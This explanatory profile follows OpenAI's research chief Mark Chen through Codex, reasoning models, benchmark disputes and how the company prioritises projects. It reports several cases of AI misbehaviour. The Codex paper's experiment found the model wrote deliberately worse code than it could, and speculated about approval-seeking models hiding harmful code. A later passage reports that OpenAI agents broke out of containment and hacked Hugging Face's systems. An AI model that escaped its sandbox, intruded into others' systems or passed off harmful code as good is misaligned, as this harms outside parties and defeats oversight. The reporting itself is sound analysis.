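# Mark Chen on OpenAI's reasoning models, research direction and AGI progress

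## From trading to research chief, and the Codex paper

Mark Chen is the chief research officer of OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT. He and the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, direct its research, deciding which models the company trains and which projects get its scarce computing power. His views on the future of AI therefore have some influence on what happens next. He has seen results that outsiders have not, but he also has an interest in defending his company, so his statements are worth checking against later evidence.

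Four episodes can be used for such a check: a 2021 paper on Codex, a model that writes computer code; OpenAI's bet on models that reason at length before they answer; its choice of projects as it works toward an automated researcher; and Chen's 2026 defence of the company's safety record, after its AI agents had broken into outside computer systems. The Codex paper is the earliest and already contains most of the ideas needed to understand the later episodes.

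### From MIT to OpenAI

Chen's parents worked at Bell Labs in New Jersey. The family later moved to California and then to Taiwan, where he went to high school. He told the story himself in Arm's *Tech Unheard Episode 7*, a podcast from the chip designer Arm. He studied mathematics and computer science at MIT, expecting to become a mathematician, and took up programming only near the end, when a roommate goaded him into it. (Some profile pages, Neuronfeed's *Mark Chen* among them, give him a Caltech degree and an NYU doctorate. Chen's own account contradicts both: he names MIT, and he entered OpenAI through a residency for people without a PhD in the field.)

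An internship at the trading firm Jane Street drew him into finance, where he spent five or six years, first at a hedge fund and then as a partner in a high-frequency trading firm. He told Arm that trading taught him rigour in experiments, because a model is judged by how much money it makes, which nobody can fudge. He liked the culture less. In a podcast interview, *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), he said that people in trading hide what they discover, and that the same firms compete year after year, each getting a little faster, while people outside the industry barely notice.

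AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, prompted Chen to leave trading. He did not play Go and had not been reading AI research. After the match, he set out to reproduce DQN, or deep Q-network, in his hours after work. DQN was an earlier program that played many Atari games at a superhuman level. It was trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task, receives a score, and is adjusted towards the attempts that scored well. DQN took the game screen as input and was trained on the game's own score. It learned to estimate how many points each joystick move would eventually bring.

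He joined OpenAI in 2018, when by his recollection it had about 20 people, and trained under Ilya Sutskever, one of its founders. He arrived as "somewhat of a skeptic" about artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that matches people across most intellectual work, but the models' progress changed his mind. Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced Chen's promotion to chief research officer on 24 March 2025 in OpenAI's *Leadership updates* (2025), with a brief to push the frontier "in capability and safety" and to tie research closely to products. His LinkedIn profile dated the job from January, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). He still held it at the end of September 2026, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Research Chief Defends Safety Record After Agent Hacks* (2026). He also helps coach the US team for the International Olympiad in Informatics, the world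 programming championship for school students.

Chen got into research by copying published papers, and he still recommends it. In *OpenAI's Research Playbook* (2026), a filmed interview, he said people who want to develop judgement in research should copy papers they admire until their own training curves match the published ones. The systems he copied in 2018 included PixelCNN, a network that generates an image one pixel at a time. His first large paper addressed the same problem with a different kind of network.

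### Image GPT

Modern language models begin with pretraining, the first and broadest stage, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large dataset. Nobody has to label the data, because the text itself contains the right answers. By 2019 OpenAI had shown with GPT-2 that this method could produce coherent paragraphs. It was not yet clear whether it would also work on data other than language.

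In *Generative Pretraining from Pixels*, a paper for the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning, Chen, Radford and colleagues applied the GPT-2 design to images. They shrank each picture to 32, 48 or 64 pixels a side, reduced its colours to a palette of 512, and laid the pixels out in one row, left to right and top to bottom. Their model, Image GPT, learned to predict each pixel from those before it. Its design did not specify that pictures have two dimensions, or that the pixel directly above is a neighbour.

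The trained model could plausibly complete an image from half of it. The researchers were more interested in whether it had learned to recognize what images showed. They tested this with a linear probe, which meant freezing the model, recording its internal activity for each picture, and fitting a simple classifier to those numbers. If a simple classifier can tell cats from trucks, the model must already have done most of the work of distinguishing them. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, the probe reached 96.3%, against 95.3% for SimCLR, the best rival trained without labels. On the harder ImageNet, the largest version reached 72.0%, below SimCLR's 76.5%. The most useful features were in the middle layers of the network. The researchers guessed that the first half of the network assembles a picture of the whole image and the second half turns it back into a prediction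 about one pixel.

ImageNet accuracy rose with model size. At the lowest resolution, a model with 76 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) reached 41.9%, one with 455 million reached 54.5%, and one with 1.4 billion reached 60.3%. Models that predicted pixels better also had better features.

OpenAI's summary of the work, *Image GPT*, reports that one version took roughly 2,500 days to train on a single V100, a graphics chip of the time, while a rival method needed about 70 days for similar results. The company called Image GPT a proof of concept and ruled out practical use. To reduce the computation, vision researchers soon began cutting images into patches instead of using single pixels. *Rejuvenating image-GPT as Strong Visual Representation Learners* (2023) explains that this makes the sequence far shorter.

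Chen remains proud of the paper because of what followed. A design that handles both words and pixels can let a written request steer the picture, which is more or less how DALL·E, OpenAI's 2021 image generator, worked. *Illiterate DALL-E Learns to Compose* (2021) describes it as an Image GPT conditioned on a text prompt. Chen's role in the well-known projects of these years varied. The introduction to his Arm interview credits him with leading the teams that created DALL·E, developed Codex and enabled GPT-4 to take in images, although Aditya Ramesh was first author of the DALL·E paper. Chen is listed 21st of 31 authors on the 2020 paper that introduced the language model GPT-3. He also co-wrote a 2020 paper on scaling laws in images, video and mathematics, with Tom Henighan as first author, and the 2021 paper on the image generator GLIDE. Of all these papers, he is first author only on those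 for Image GPT and Codex.

### What Codex was and how its makers tested it

GPT-3 could write simple programs from a description, though nobody had trained it to. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested how well a model could do this if it was trained on code. Chen is the first of 58 listed authors, six of whom contributed equally. In May 2020 the team collected Python files from 54 million public repositories on GitHub, the main site where programmers share code. They removed files that looked machine-generated or had very long lines, then used the remaining 159 gigabytes to further train GPT models with up to 12 billion parameters. To their surprise, starting from a model already trained on English text gave no better results than starting from scratch, though training took less time. A version of the resulting model, Codex, later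 powered GitHub Copilot, a tool that completes code as a programmer types.

The training followed a scaling law, a measured pattern in which a model's prediction error falls as its size, data and training computation grow. For Codex, the error was proportional to N to the power −0.13, where N is the number of parameters. A model ten times larger therefore had about 26% less error, since 10 to the power −0.13 is 0.74. Chen has relied on such curves ever since. In *OpenAI’s Research Playbook* he said that they had held for almost ten orders of magnitude and that he saw no reason for them to stop. But he told Arm that while one can forecast how accurately a model of a given size will predict text, one can't forecast which abilities will come with that accuracy. Nobody could have predicted from the curve, he said, that GPT-3 would learn new tasks from a few examples in its prompt.

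So abilities need their own tests. The Codex team built a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for scoring and comparing models, called HumanEval. Each of its 164 problems gives the model the first line of a Python function and a short description of what the function should do, and the model has to write the rest. The team wrote every problem by hand because Codex had trained on GitHub, which already held solutions to most published exercises.

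They also changed how answers were marked. Earlier work had often compared a program's text with a model solution, which makes little sense for code because programs that look very different can do the same job, and small differences in text can change what a program does. HumanEval instead runs each program against several unit tests, 7.7 per problem on average, which check that a given input produces the right output. An answer counts only if it passes all of them. When they also scored Codex's answers by comparing text, the scores for right and wrong programs overlapped heavily.

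| Model | Solved with one sample | Solved within 100 samples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, 6 billion parameters | 11.6% | 27.7% |
| Codex, 300 million | 13.2% | 36.3% |
| Codex, 12 billion | 28.8% | 72.3% |
| Codex-S, 12 billion | 37.7% | 77.5% |

GPT-3 solved none of the problems. GPT-J was a free model from outside OpenAI that had seen some code in training. Codex-S was Codex after further training on correct, self-contained functions, closer in kind to the test. (For the 12-billion Codex with 100 samples the paper's abstract gives 70.2%, slightly under the figure in its results.)

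### Many tries at one problem

The right-hand column needs a definition. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem passes its tests. One could simply make k attempts and look, but the result would jump about from run to run. The authors instead drew n attempts, 200 in their case, counted the c correct ones, and computed

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k items out of n. The fraction is the share of picks that contain only wrong answers, so one minus the fraction is the share with at least one right answer. The benchmark score is the average over all problems.

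Suppose a model makes 10 attempts and 3 are correct. For k = 1, the formula gives 1 − 7/10 = 0.30. For k = 5, there are 252 ways to pick five attempts, and 21 of them contain only wrong attempts, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. Treating the five attempts as independent, each with a 30% chance of success, gives 0.83, but *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* showed that this simpler method is biased. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2024) lists pass@k, with this estimator, as a principal measure for the field.

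Some problems were easy for Codex and others nearly hopeless, so ten tries solved only 46.8% of them. If every problem had matched the average single-try success rate of 28.8%, ten tries would have solved about 97%. The paper shows three examples, with single-try success probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. In a hundred tries, Codex would almost certainly solve the second and would have about a 39% chance of solving the third, so repeated tries could find correct programs that it seldom produced first.

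The gain from 28.8% to 72.3% is the most interesting result in the paper, seen from 2026, and it required no new training. It came from test-time compute, the computation used to answer a question rather than to train the model. With 100 tries, the 300-million-parameter Codex even beat a single try by the 12-billion-parameter version, which was forty times larger. Reasoning models such as o1, which OpenAI released in 2024, also use more computation per question to get better answers, but they work at length on one answer instead of producing many short ones as Codex did.

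The right answer still has to be picked out of the hundred, and that problem mattered for everything that followed. HumanEval's score assumes a perfect judge that has the tests. When Chen and colleagues instead picked the answer to which Codex-S gave the highest average probability, the share of solved problems fell from 77.5% to 44.5%. They tried a more realistic filter on APPS, a set of harder contest-style problems. They generated 1,000 programs, kept those that handled the three worked examples in the problem statement, and then submitted one. Success on the introductory problems rose from 4% to 23%. Extra computation helps most where a machine can check the result. In an appendix, Chen and colleagues suggested that automated tests might also help to supply the score for reinforcement learning, and noted that code generation could come to need more computing than Codex's training "if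 significant inference is used to tackle challenging problems". They did not propose a research programme on either point.

Codex was still weak at programming. Chen and his co-authors expected that a strong student who had completed an introductory course would solve more of the problems. When they chained simple text operations together in one request, each added step cut the success rate by a factor of two or three. The models improved quickly, though. A successor, code-davinci-002, solved 47.0% of HumanEval with one sample per problem and 92.1% with 100, according to *A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* (2023).

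The larger change was from writing single functions, as Codex did, to acting over many steps with tools such as a code editor or a browser. Models that work this way are called agents. Chen's example for Arm was Operator, an OpenAI product that takes a computer screen as input and outputs clicks and keystrokes. Constantin (2026) noted in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* that by September 2026 OpenAI was reporting 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) described models that operate computers, collaborate with each other and carry out research projects.

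### What the authors feared

The paper ends with a long hazard analysis, which was unusual for a technical paper, and it expresses the hope that such analyses will become a norm. Chen is listed first among the paper's 58 authors, but one cannot tell how much of the analysis is his own thinking.

The Codex paper's best experiment concerns alignment, the work of making a model pursue what its developers and users intend. Chen and his colleagues showed Codex three solved problems before each new one. When those solutions contained subtle bugs, Codex wrote buggier code than it did after clean ones, even when explicitly told to write correct code. A model trained to continue text in the style of what came before will follow bad code with more bad code. They called this misalignment, because the model was able to do what the user wanted but did something else. The gap widened as the models grew,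 and they expected the problem to get worse with scale. They wrote that a capable model trained to win users' approval might one day produce code that looks good on careful inspection but does something harmful.

The buggy examples may merely have confused the model, but the Codex paper considers this unlikely, since GitHub is full of poor code and Codex had seen plenty of it. The paper's verdict, though not the gap it measured, also depends on the plausible assumption that Codex could easily have learned to recognise an instruction to write correct code, which the experiment did not test.

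They were calmer about misuse, judging that Codex did not "materially lower the barrier to entry for malware development". It struggled to write common attacks on databases, but easily wrote a program that encrypts every file in a folder, a component of ransomware. It was worse than rudimentary scanning tools at finding security holes, though the researchers expected sufficiently capable models to eventually excel at finding the subtler holes that scanners miss. They ran all generated programs inside a sandbox, a sealed environment with a firewall, so that nothing could damage the host machine or send data out. Five years later, Newsroom America reported that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken out of containment and hacked into the computers of Hugging Face, another AI company.

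## The bet on reasoning models

Codex wrote each program in one pass and could not plan first or go back to fix a mistake. Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced with o1 in September 2024, write out their working, called the chain of thought, before they answer.

### How a reasoning model learns

Bob McGrew, a former head of research at OpenAI, explained the need for reasoning models with an example from arithmetic. In Sequoia Capital's 2025 podcast *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, he pointed out that most people can multiply two five-digit numbers with a scratch pad, but not on the spot. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and does roughly the same amount of calculation for each one. If it has to answer immediately, the whole solution must fit into the calculation for the first few tokens. Writing out intermediate steps first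 lets it build on them.

Pretraining is a poor way to teach a model to reason. McGrew said people publish their finished work but not most of the thinking behind it, so a model has little to imitate. It had to find useful chains of thought itself, through reinforcement learning.

OpenAI has not published its exact algorithm, but the general procedure is well known. Training starts from a pretrained model, which can already do a good deal of mathematics and coding. The model receives a problem with a checkable answer and makes several attempts, each a chain of thought followed by an answer. A grader scores the answers, and the algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make the text of successful attempts more likely and that of failed attempts less likely. Suppose 2 of 16 attempts succeed, and in both the model first tried its formula on a small case. The adjustment makes such checks slightly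 more likely, although nobody told the model to check anything. Useful habits accumulate over a very large number of problems. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 learned in this way to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and change its approach when stuck. *o1 a technical primer* describes this as implicit search, in which the model explores alternatives within one running text, with no separate program to manage the search.

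More test-time compute can improve the answers in two ways. The model can write a longer chain of thought, with more room to work out intermediate results, check them and try other approaches. Or it can make many attempts, as Codex did, from which one is chosen.

Most of o1's gain on the AIME, an exam for the strongest high-school mathematicians in the United States, came from training and the long chain of thought, with a smaller part from repeated sampling. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without this training, solved 12% of the 2024 problems, while o1 solved 74% with a single attempt at each. A majority vote among 64 attempts raised that to 83%, because wrong answers tend to differ from one another while right ones agree. o1 reached 93% when OpenAI drew 1,000 attempts and ranked them with a scoring function trained for the purpose. On Codeforces, a site for programming contests, o1 reached the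 89th percentile of human competitors, against the 11th for GPT-4o.

OpenAI also found that o1's AIME accuracy rose steadily with both more reinforcement learning and more thinking time per question. It plotted both curves against the logarithm of compute, so each further gain required multiplying the amount of compute.

### Why OpenAI made the bet

Before o1, OpenAI already had a method that worked, which was to pretrain a model to predict text and then post-train it to be a helpful assistant. In *OpenAI's Research Playbook*, Chen recalled that colleagues naturally asked about reasoning, "Why do something when you have a machine that works?" He credited Pachocki, Sutskever and others with the conviction to push on, and said it still took a lot of steering to get the whole company behind the idea.

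McGrew told Sequoia Capital that OpenAI began experimenting with test-time compute around 2020 and started developing reasoning in earnest in 2021. Its interest in reinforcement learning goes back further. Chen and Pachocki explained in a joint interview, *From Vibe Coding to Vibe Researching* (2025), that OpenAI had long struggled to find an environment where such training would teach a model anything about the real world. One idea was to simulate an island whose inhabitants would learn to collaborate and compete. Pretrained language models solved the problem because they already had a detailed grasp of human language that reinforcement learning could build on.

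Pachocki places the turning point in mid-2023, when a project called RLSlow produced the first results that convinced him the training would scale. He and a colleague spent that night at the office, trying to take in that they would see machines "meaningfully smarter than ourselves" in their lifetime. o1 came out about a year later.

These recollections all come from people whose bet had already succeeded, and the sceptics' argument appears only in Chen's one-line question. Chen does not present the idea as his own. The credits of OpenAI's main paper on reasoning and programming list him under leadership, with Pachocki, Jerry Tworek and Lukasz Kaiser.

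### The o3 announcement

Chen was more visible at the launch of the next model, o3, which he and Altman presented in a livestream on 20 December 2024. According to Willison's live notes, the slides showed it scoring 96.7% on the AIME.

They also brought in ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs a benchmark called ARC-AGI. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. People find most of the puzzles easy. GPT-3 solved none in 2020, and GPT-4o managed 5% in 2024. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives the results of two runs on 100 puzzles that were not public:

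| | Low compute | High compute |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per puzzle | 6 | 1,024 |
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Estimated cost per puzzle | $26 | $4,560 |
| Time per puzzle | 1.3 minutes | 13.8 minutes |

ARC Prize revised the costs in December 2025, using the price of a later model, o3-pro. A human solver costs about $5 per puzzle. The high-compute run used about 172 times as much computation as the other run and roughly halved the error rate, from 24.3% to 12.5%. Both runs averaged about 56,000 tokens per attempt, based on ARC Prize's token counts, so the extra computation went into more attempts rather than longer ones.

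ARC Prize called the result a genuine breakthrough that GPT-4 could not have achieved with any amount of extra computation. It did not consider o3 AGI, because the model still failed some very easy puzzles. OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on 75% of the benchmark's public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had not tested one without that training.

The other headline figure came from FrontierMath, a set of original problems that typically take a specialist several hours. *Nobody's perfect OpenAI o3 o4 reasoning models have some kinks* quotes Chen as saying that o3 got over 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings". The next-best model at the time scored 2%. Crouse (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s o3* that Epoch AI, the research institute that built the benchmark, tested the released o3 in April 2025 and got about 10%.

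Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives several possible reasons for the gap. OpenAI may have used a more powerful scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work), used more test-time compute, or run o3 on an older set of 180 problems, while Epoch AI used 290. Results on ARC-AGI help somewhat in choosing between these explanations. On the first version of ARC-AGI, the released o3 scored 41% at its low setting and 53% at medium, also far below the December figures, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025). OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released model was different from the preview, was tuned for chat, and used less test-time compute. The released model also had not been trained directly on the puzzles.

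Much of the FrontierMath gap probably has the same cause. Chen's figure may well have been accurate for the system he described, and he stated the condition. But the public could not buy that system, and a customer who remembered only "25%" would have expected too much of o3. The benchmark was also not fully independent, because OpenAI had funded it and had access to much of it. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* acknowledges that many of the contributors did not know the details.

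Both tests quickly became outdated. Even in December 2024, a large ensemble of low-compute programs could score 81% on ARC-AGI's private puzzles, and ARC Prize introduced a harder version in March 2025, on which the released o3 initially scored under 3%. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a new edition of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, so old and new scores are not strictly comparable. Still, scores are now much higher. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 87% on the main set and 88% on the hardest tier, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

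### Hand-built and learned strategies

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) compares two ways to get a correct program from a model that can produce one somewhere among thousands of attempts. Engineers can write elaborate rules for finding it, or they can train the model further and hope that it learns to check its own work.

For the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), the contest whose US team Chen helps coach, OpenAI gave o1 extra reinforcement learning on programming and called the result o1-ioi. Its engineers then designed a procedure for choosing submissions. They split each of the six problems into its scored subtasks and had the model write 10,000 programs for each subtask. The model also wrote generators for 256 random test inputs. The system grouped programs that gave identical outputs on all of these inputs, to avoid submitting many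 that were probably versions of the same solution. It ranked the groups using a learned quality score and the programs' failures on tests, then submitted up to 50 programs per problem, starting with the hardest subtask.

o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600, about the middle of the human field. Fifty randomly chosen submissions would have averaged 156, so the selection procedure added nearly 60 points. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it would have scored 362.14, just above the gold-medal line of about 360. As with Codex, the difficulty was picking the right programs.

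Later OpenAI gave o3 the same six problems. It drew 1,024 attempts per problem and submitted the 50 on which the model had used the most computation, without splitting the problems into subtasks or clustering the attempts. o3 scored 395.64. In training, o3 had learned its own way to check programs. When a fast solution was hard to verify, it often wrote a second program that was slow but simple, ran both on small inputs and compared the results.

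| System | Codeforces rating | IOI 2024 points, 50 submissions per problem |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 808 | not reported |
| o1 | 1673 | not reported |
| o1-ioi with the hand-built procedure | 2214 | 213 |
| o3, early versions | 2724 | 395.64 |

Codeforces ratings work much like chess ratings. The chance that competitor A finishes ahead of competitor B is about 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)), where R is the rating. With its 510-point lead, o3 should finish ahead of o1-ioi in about 95% of contests.

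The comparison favours learned strategies but does not isolate their effect, because o3 also had more reinforcement learning than o1-ioi, and OpenAI tested it after the olympiad, using a version trained on newer data. (The contest took place after that data ended, and a search found no leaked problems.) People still designed parts of the selection process. Somebody chose the rule of submitting the 50 most laborious attempts, and on Codeforces a learned scoring function ranked o3's many attempts. But o3 did not need the strategies that engineers had built specially for the olympiad. It also did better on ordinary software work, scoring 22.8 points higher than o1 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues.

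Programming contests soon became less useful as tests too. By September 2025 an OpenAI system had come second in a contest on the Japanese site AtCoder, and in *From Vibe Coding to Vibe Researching* the two research chiefs described such competitions as close to saturated. A month later a team at the chip company NVIDIA won gold-level marks on the 2025 olympiad with gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek et al., 2025) describes how the team generated many solutions, then clustered and ranked them. This procedure closely resembles the one OpenAI had dropped, so hand-built selection evidently still helps a weaker model.

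### DeepSeek's answer

OpenAI soon had competition in reasoning models. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which rivalled an OpenAI model on mathematics and code, and published a paper on how it had trained the model. Chen said publicly that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. The same month, OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, a practice called distillation.

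These statements can both be true, because Chen was talking about a method and the allegation concerns data. The evidence supports him on the method. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, which Chen helped lead and which came out a month later, also treats R1 as independent evidence that learned chains of thought work. Gibney (2025), in *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, reported that by September 2025 a researcher said the evidence was "fairly clear" that pure reinforcement learning gives very high performance.

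DeepSeek could hardly have copied o1's full chains of thought through the product, because OpenAI showed users only a summary of them. OpenAI hid the full chains mainly to keep them useful for safety monitoring, though Pachocki says preventing distillation was a secondary reason. A rival could still have trained on the finished answers, which were visible.

Chen told the interviewer Matthew Berman in August 2025 that OpenAI's research roadmap had hardly changed in several years, even after DeepSeek's releases, including R1. He praised DeepSeek's work on model architecture and efficient code.

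### GPT-5

Until the summer of 2025, OpenAI sold two families of models. The GPT series answered immediately, and the o-series thought for a long time first. Users had to guess which one a question needed. GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, was meant to remove that choice by thinking only as long as a request required.

In the interview with Berman, Chen said that GPT-5 "marries" pretraining and reasoning, and that this was harder than it sounds. The post-training team first had to make the reasoning models much faster and more reliable. Judging how long to think is a separate research problem. OpenAI's earlier coding models spent too little time on the hardest problems and too much on easy ones, according to *From Vibe Coding to Vibe Researching*.

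GPT-5's reception was mixed. Some users missed GPT-4o's manner and wanted it back. The familiar benchmarks also had little room to show progress, and some launch scores rose only from 98% to 99%. Chen and Pachocki replied that such small gains no longer mattered much, and pointed to physicists and mathematicians who had found that GPT-5 could do some work that earlier models could not. For most people, the important change was probably that they now got a reasoning model without having to ask for one.

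### Is pretraining dead?

Chen firmly rejects the view, encouraged by the success of reasoning models, that pretraining has reached its limit. In *OpenAI's Research Playbook* he said that people had announced the end of scaling many times, each time because of a bottleneck that better engineering or a new research idea then removed. He therefore expects scaling laws, which have held over almost ten orders of magnitude, to keep holding.

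McGrew took a different view in 2025. He told Sequoia Capital that pretraining was reaching diminishing returns, though he did not think progress had stalled. Each further gain in intelligence requires multiplying the computation used, which eventually means waiting years for a new data centre, while work on reasoning could produce large gains within months. He expected pretraining to matter mainly as the way to introduce better architectures.

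Chen and McGrew disagree less than their slogans suggest, because a scaling law can hold even when further gains require enormous resources. With the exponent that Chen's team measured for Codex, halving the model's error would take about 200 times as many parameters. Chen is saying that the trend continues, and McGrew is saying that the next gains from it would take more resources than the alternatives. McGrew's advice fitted 2025, when reasoning was new and had easy improvements left, but it looks less complete now. OpenAI renewed its push on pretraining in late 2025, and Pachocki wrote in September 2026 that better pretraining was making models much smarter even when they used no written reasoning. Reinforcement learning also depends on pretraining, since it can only strengthen good chains of thought that the model already sometimes produces.

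Chen admits that reinforcement learning has its own limit, because it needs a way to grade answers. In mathematics and programming an answer is right or wrong, but two experts can disagree wildly about a piece of creative writing. He said that reinforcement learning applies least directly where work is hard to grade. The pattern was already visible at the launch of o1, when human judges strongly preferred the preview version to GPT-4o for mathematics, code and data analysis, but not for some language tasks. Pachocki likewise wrote in 2026 that current algorithms generally improve easily measured abilities faster than others.

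Chen said researchers are working on ways round this. OpenAI needs these methods for its own plans because research is also hard to grade. A proof of a famous conjecture may be easy to recognise, but finding one can take years of deciding which fields to draw on and which questions to ask. For most of that time, there is no answer to grade.

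## Choosing projects and automating research

Chen and Pachocki face the same difficulty in their own jobs, because they have to decide which research to support long before anyone knows whether it will work. The scarcest resource is computing power. Researchers need graphics chips (GPUs) to test almost any idea, and Chen says they propose very creative backroom deals to get them.

### Ranking 300 projects

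In *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next*, Chen described how he and Pachocki reviewed OpenAI's research projects every one to two months in 2025. They listed about 300 projects in a spreadsheet, tried to understand each one, and ranked them. OpenAI had about 500 researchers, fewer than two per project. Chen and Pachocki used the ranking to identify the company's top priorities, and OpenAI allocated GPUs accordingly. Chen said the hardest decisions were about which projects OpenAI could not fund for the moment.

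He also said that OpenAI used more computing power to explore new ideas than to train the models it releases. He argued that an incremental update puts a company ahead for a few weeks or months, while the company that finds the next big method, as OpenAI did with reasoning, gets to shape how that method develops. Chen's claim about computing power is hard to assess because he gave no breakdown, and "exploration" could mean strange new ideas or the many small trial runs that come before any large model.

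In a spring 2026 interview, transcribed by The Transcript Desk as *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*, Pachocki said another rule is to reserve a large block of OpenAI's compute for the methods that scale best, even when another use would be more efficient at the time. Those chips could always speed up many small projects a little, but a lab that keeps using them this way neglects what matters most. Before giving a method priority, he and Chen ask whether they understand it, whether it will scale, and whether later work can build on it.

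By June 2026 OpenAI was concentrating compute on fewer projects. Chen explained in *OpenAI's Research Playbook* that OpenAI has one research group for pretraining, one for reinforcement learning, and one for alignment and post-training. Each contributes perhaps three to five bets to the main plan, or nine to fifteen in all. The chiefs assign large blocks of compute to these bets, and managers get flexible pools to use on other ideas they believe in. Chen said several core parts of the plan had begun with a single researcher whom nobody had steered in that direction. The hundreds of smaller projects probably still exist, but they presumably now depend more on the managers' flexible pools.

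The break-ins of 2026 also led OpenAI to move computing resources from training towards safety. In September of that year, Chen said it had moved between 5% and 10% of them, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor*.

### Tworek's criticism

Jerry Tworek, who is listed second on the Codex paper and helped lead the reasoning work, announced on 5 January 2026 that he was leaving OpenAI. He said in Core Memory's *He Left OpenAI To Think Bigger* (2026) that he had found it hard to keep doing high-risk, pioneering work as OpenAI grew more conservative. He thought the large AI companies in general had become conservative, and that there might be bigger and better ideas elsewhere.

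Tworek's criticism deserves weight because Chen's main example of OpenAI's boldness is its decision to pursue reasoning models, and Tworek was one of the people who made that work succeed. He left five weeks after Chen's interview about exploration appeared. Both men could still be right, because a lab can spend most of its compute on experiments and prefer ones close to what already works. Pachocki's questions favor such experiments, since nobody can show in advance that a really odd idea will scale.

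Pachocki also gave a reason for OpenAI to think more about the short term than a research lab normally would. Its models now do so much of the research that their current quality affects how fast everything else moves. This argument is sensible, but it also makes Tworek's description of the company more believable. Pachocki was less sympathetic to the researchers who had left the big labs to work on continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience. He said OpenAI was already building this ability by training models to learn from the material in front of them.

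Meta lured away other researchers in 2025, including Shengjia Zhao, one of ChatGPT's creators, who became chief scientist of Meta's new superintelligence lab, and Trapit Bansal and Hongyu Ren, who had worked on reasoning models. Chen said that Meta approached half of his direct reports before it hired anyone from OpenAI, and that all of them declined. He said OpenAI does not match Meta's offers dollar for dollar. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, personally delivered soup to people he wanted to recruit, and Chen responded by bringing soup to researchers at Meta. In a June 2025 message published by Wired, Chen told his staff it felt as if someone had broken into their home and stolen something. By December he was calling the contest "kind of interesting and fun".

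### Gemini 3 and the "code red"

Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025, a few days before Chen recorded the Core Memory interview. He called it "a pretty good model" and said that OpenAI had internal models at the same level, would release them soon, and could follow them with better ones. He attributed this progress to half a year of renewed work on pretraining.

OpenAI seemed less relaxed by the time the interview came out on 1 December. Altman had declared a "code red", telling staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT and delay other projects, including advertising. The Information's *Code Red at OpenAI, Apple's AI Talent Shakeup* (2025) led with the news the next day.

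OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, about three weeks after Chen spoke. It was roughly level with Gemini 3 Pro by the companies' own figures. GPT-5.2 scored 92.4% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, against 91.9% for Gemini. On Humanity's Last Exam, a broader test of expert knowledge, Gemini led 37.5% to 34.5% when neither model could use tools. So Chen's claim held up. His advice in the same interview not to get caught up in competition seems slightly at odds with Altman's code red, though Chen was talking about research and the code red was mainly about a product.

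### The evals crisis

Chen said in the Core Memory interview that benchmarks "only tell you so much", and later, in *OpenAI's Research Playbook*, he went further and spoke of an "evals crisis". The best-known tests are saturated, meaning that models score so close to the maximum that the tests can no longer separate a good model from a better one, so a half-point lead means very little.

Scores can also mislead through overfitting, which people at OpenAI call "benchmaxing". A developer trains a model heavily on problems very similar to those in a benchmark, and the score rises, but the model may be no better at anything else. Reinforcement learning has made this easier. In *From Vibe Coding to Vibe Researching*, the two research chiefs recalled that up to GPT-4 the only method was pretraining on a lot of data, so a benchmark gave a fair idea of how well a model had generalised. Developers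 can now train a model to be an expert in one field, so an excellent score there is weaker evidence of its other abilities.

Chen has a private test for models, a puzzle about random numbers. The solver has to pick a number from 42 possibilities with equal probability, using only generators that pick from a prime number of possibilities below 42, and making as few calls to them as possible on average. Since 42 is 2 × 3 × 7, three calls are enough, one to each of those generators. Calling the generator for 41 twice is better. This gives 1,681 equally likely pairs, and 1,680 of them can be divided evenly into 42 groups. The solver has to start again only when the remaining pair comes up, once in 1,681 times, so the average is about 2.001 calls. Chen said in late 2025 that models got close to the best solution but that he had not seen one find it. He described the puzzle despite worrying that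 models might then be trained on it.

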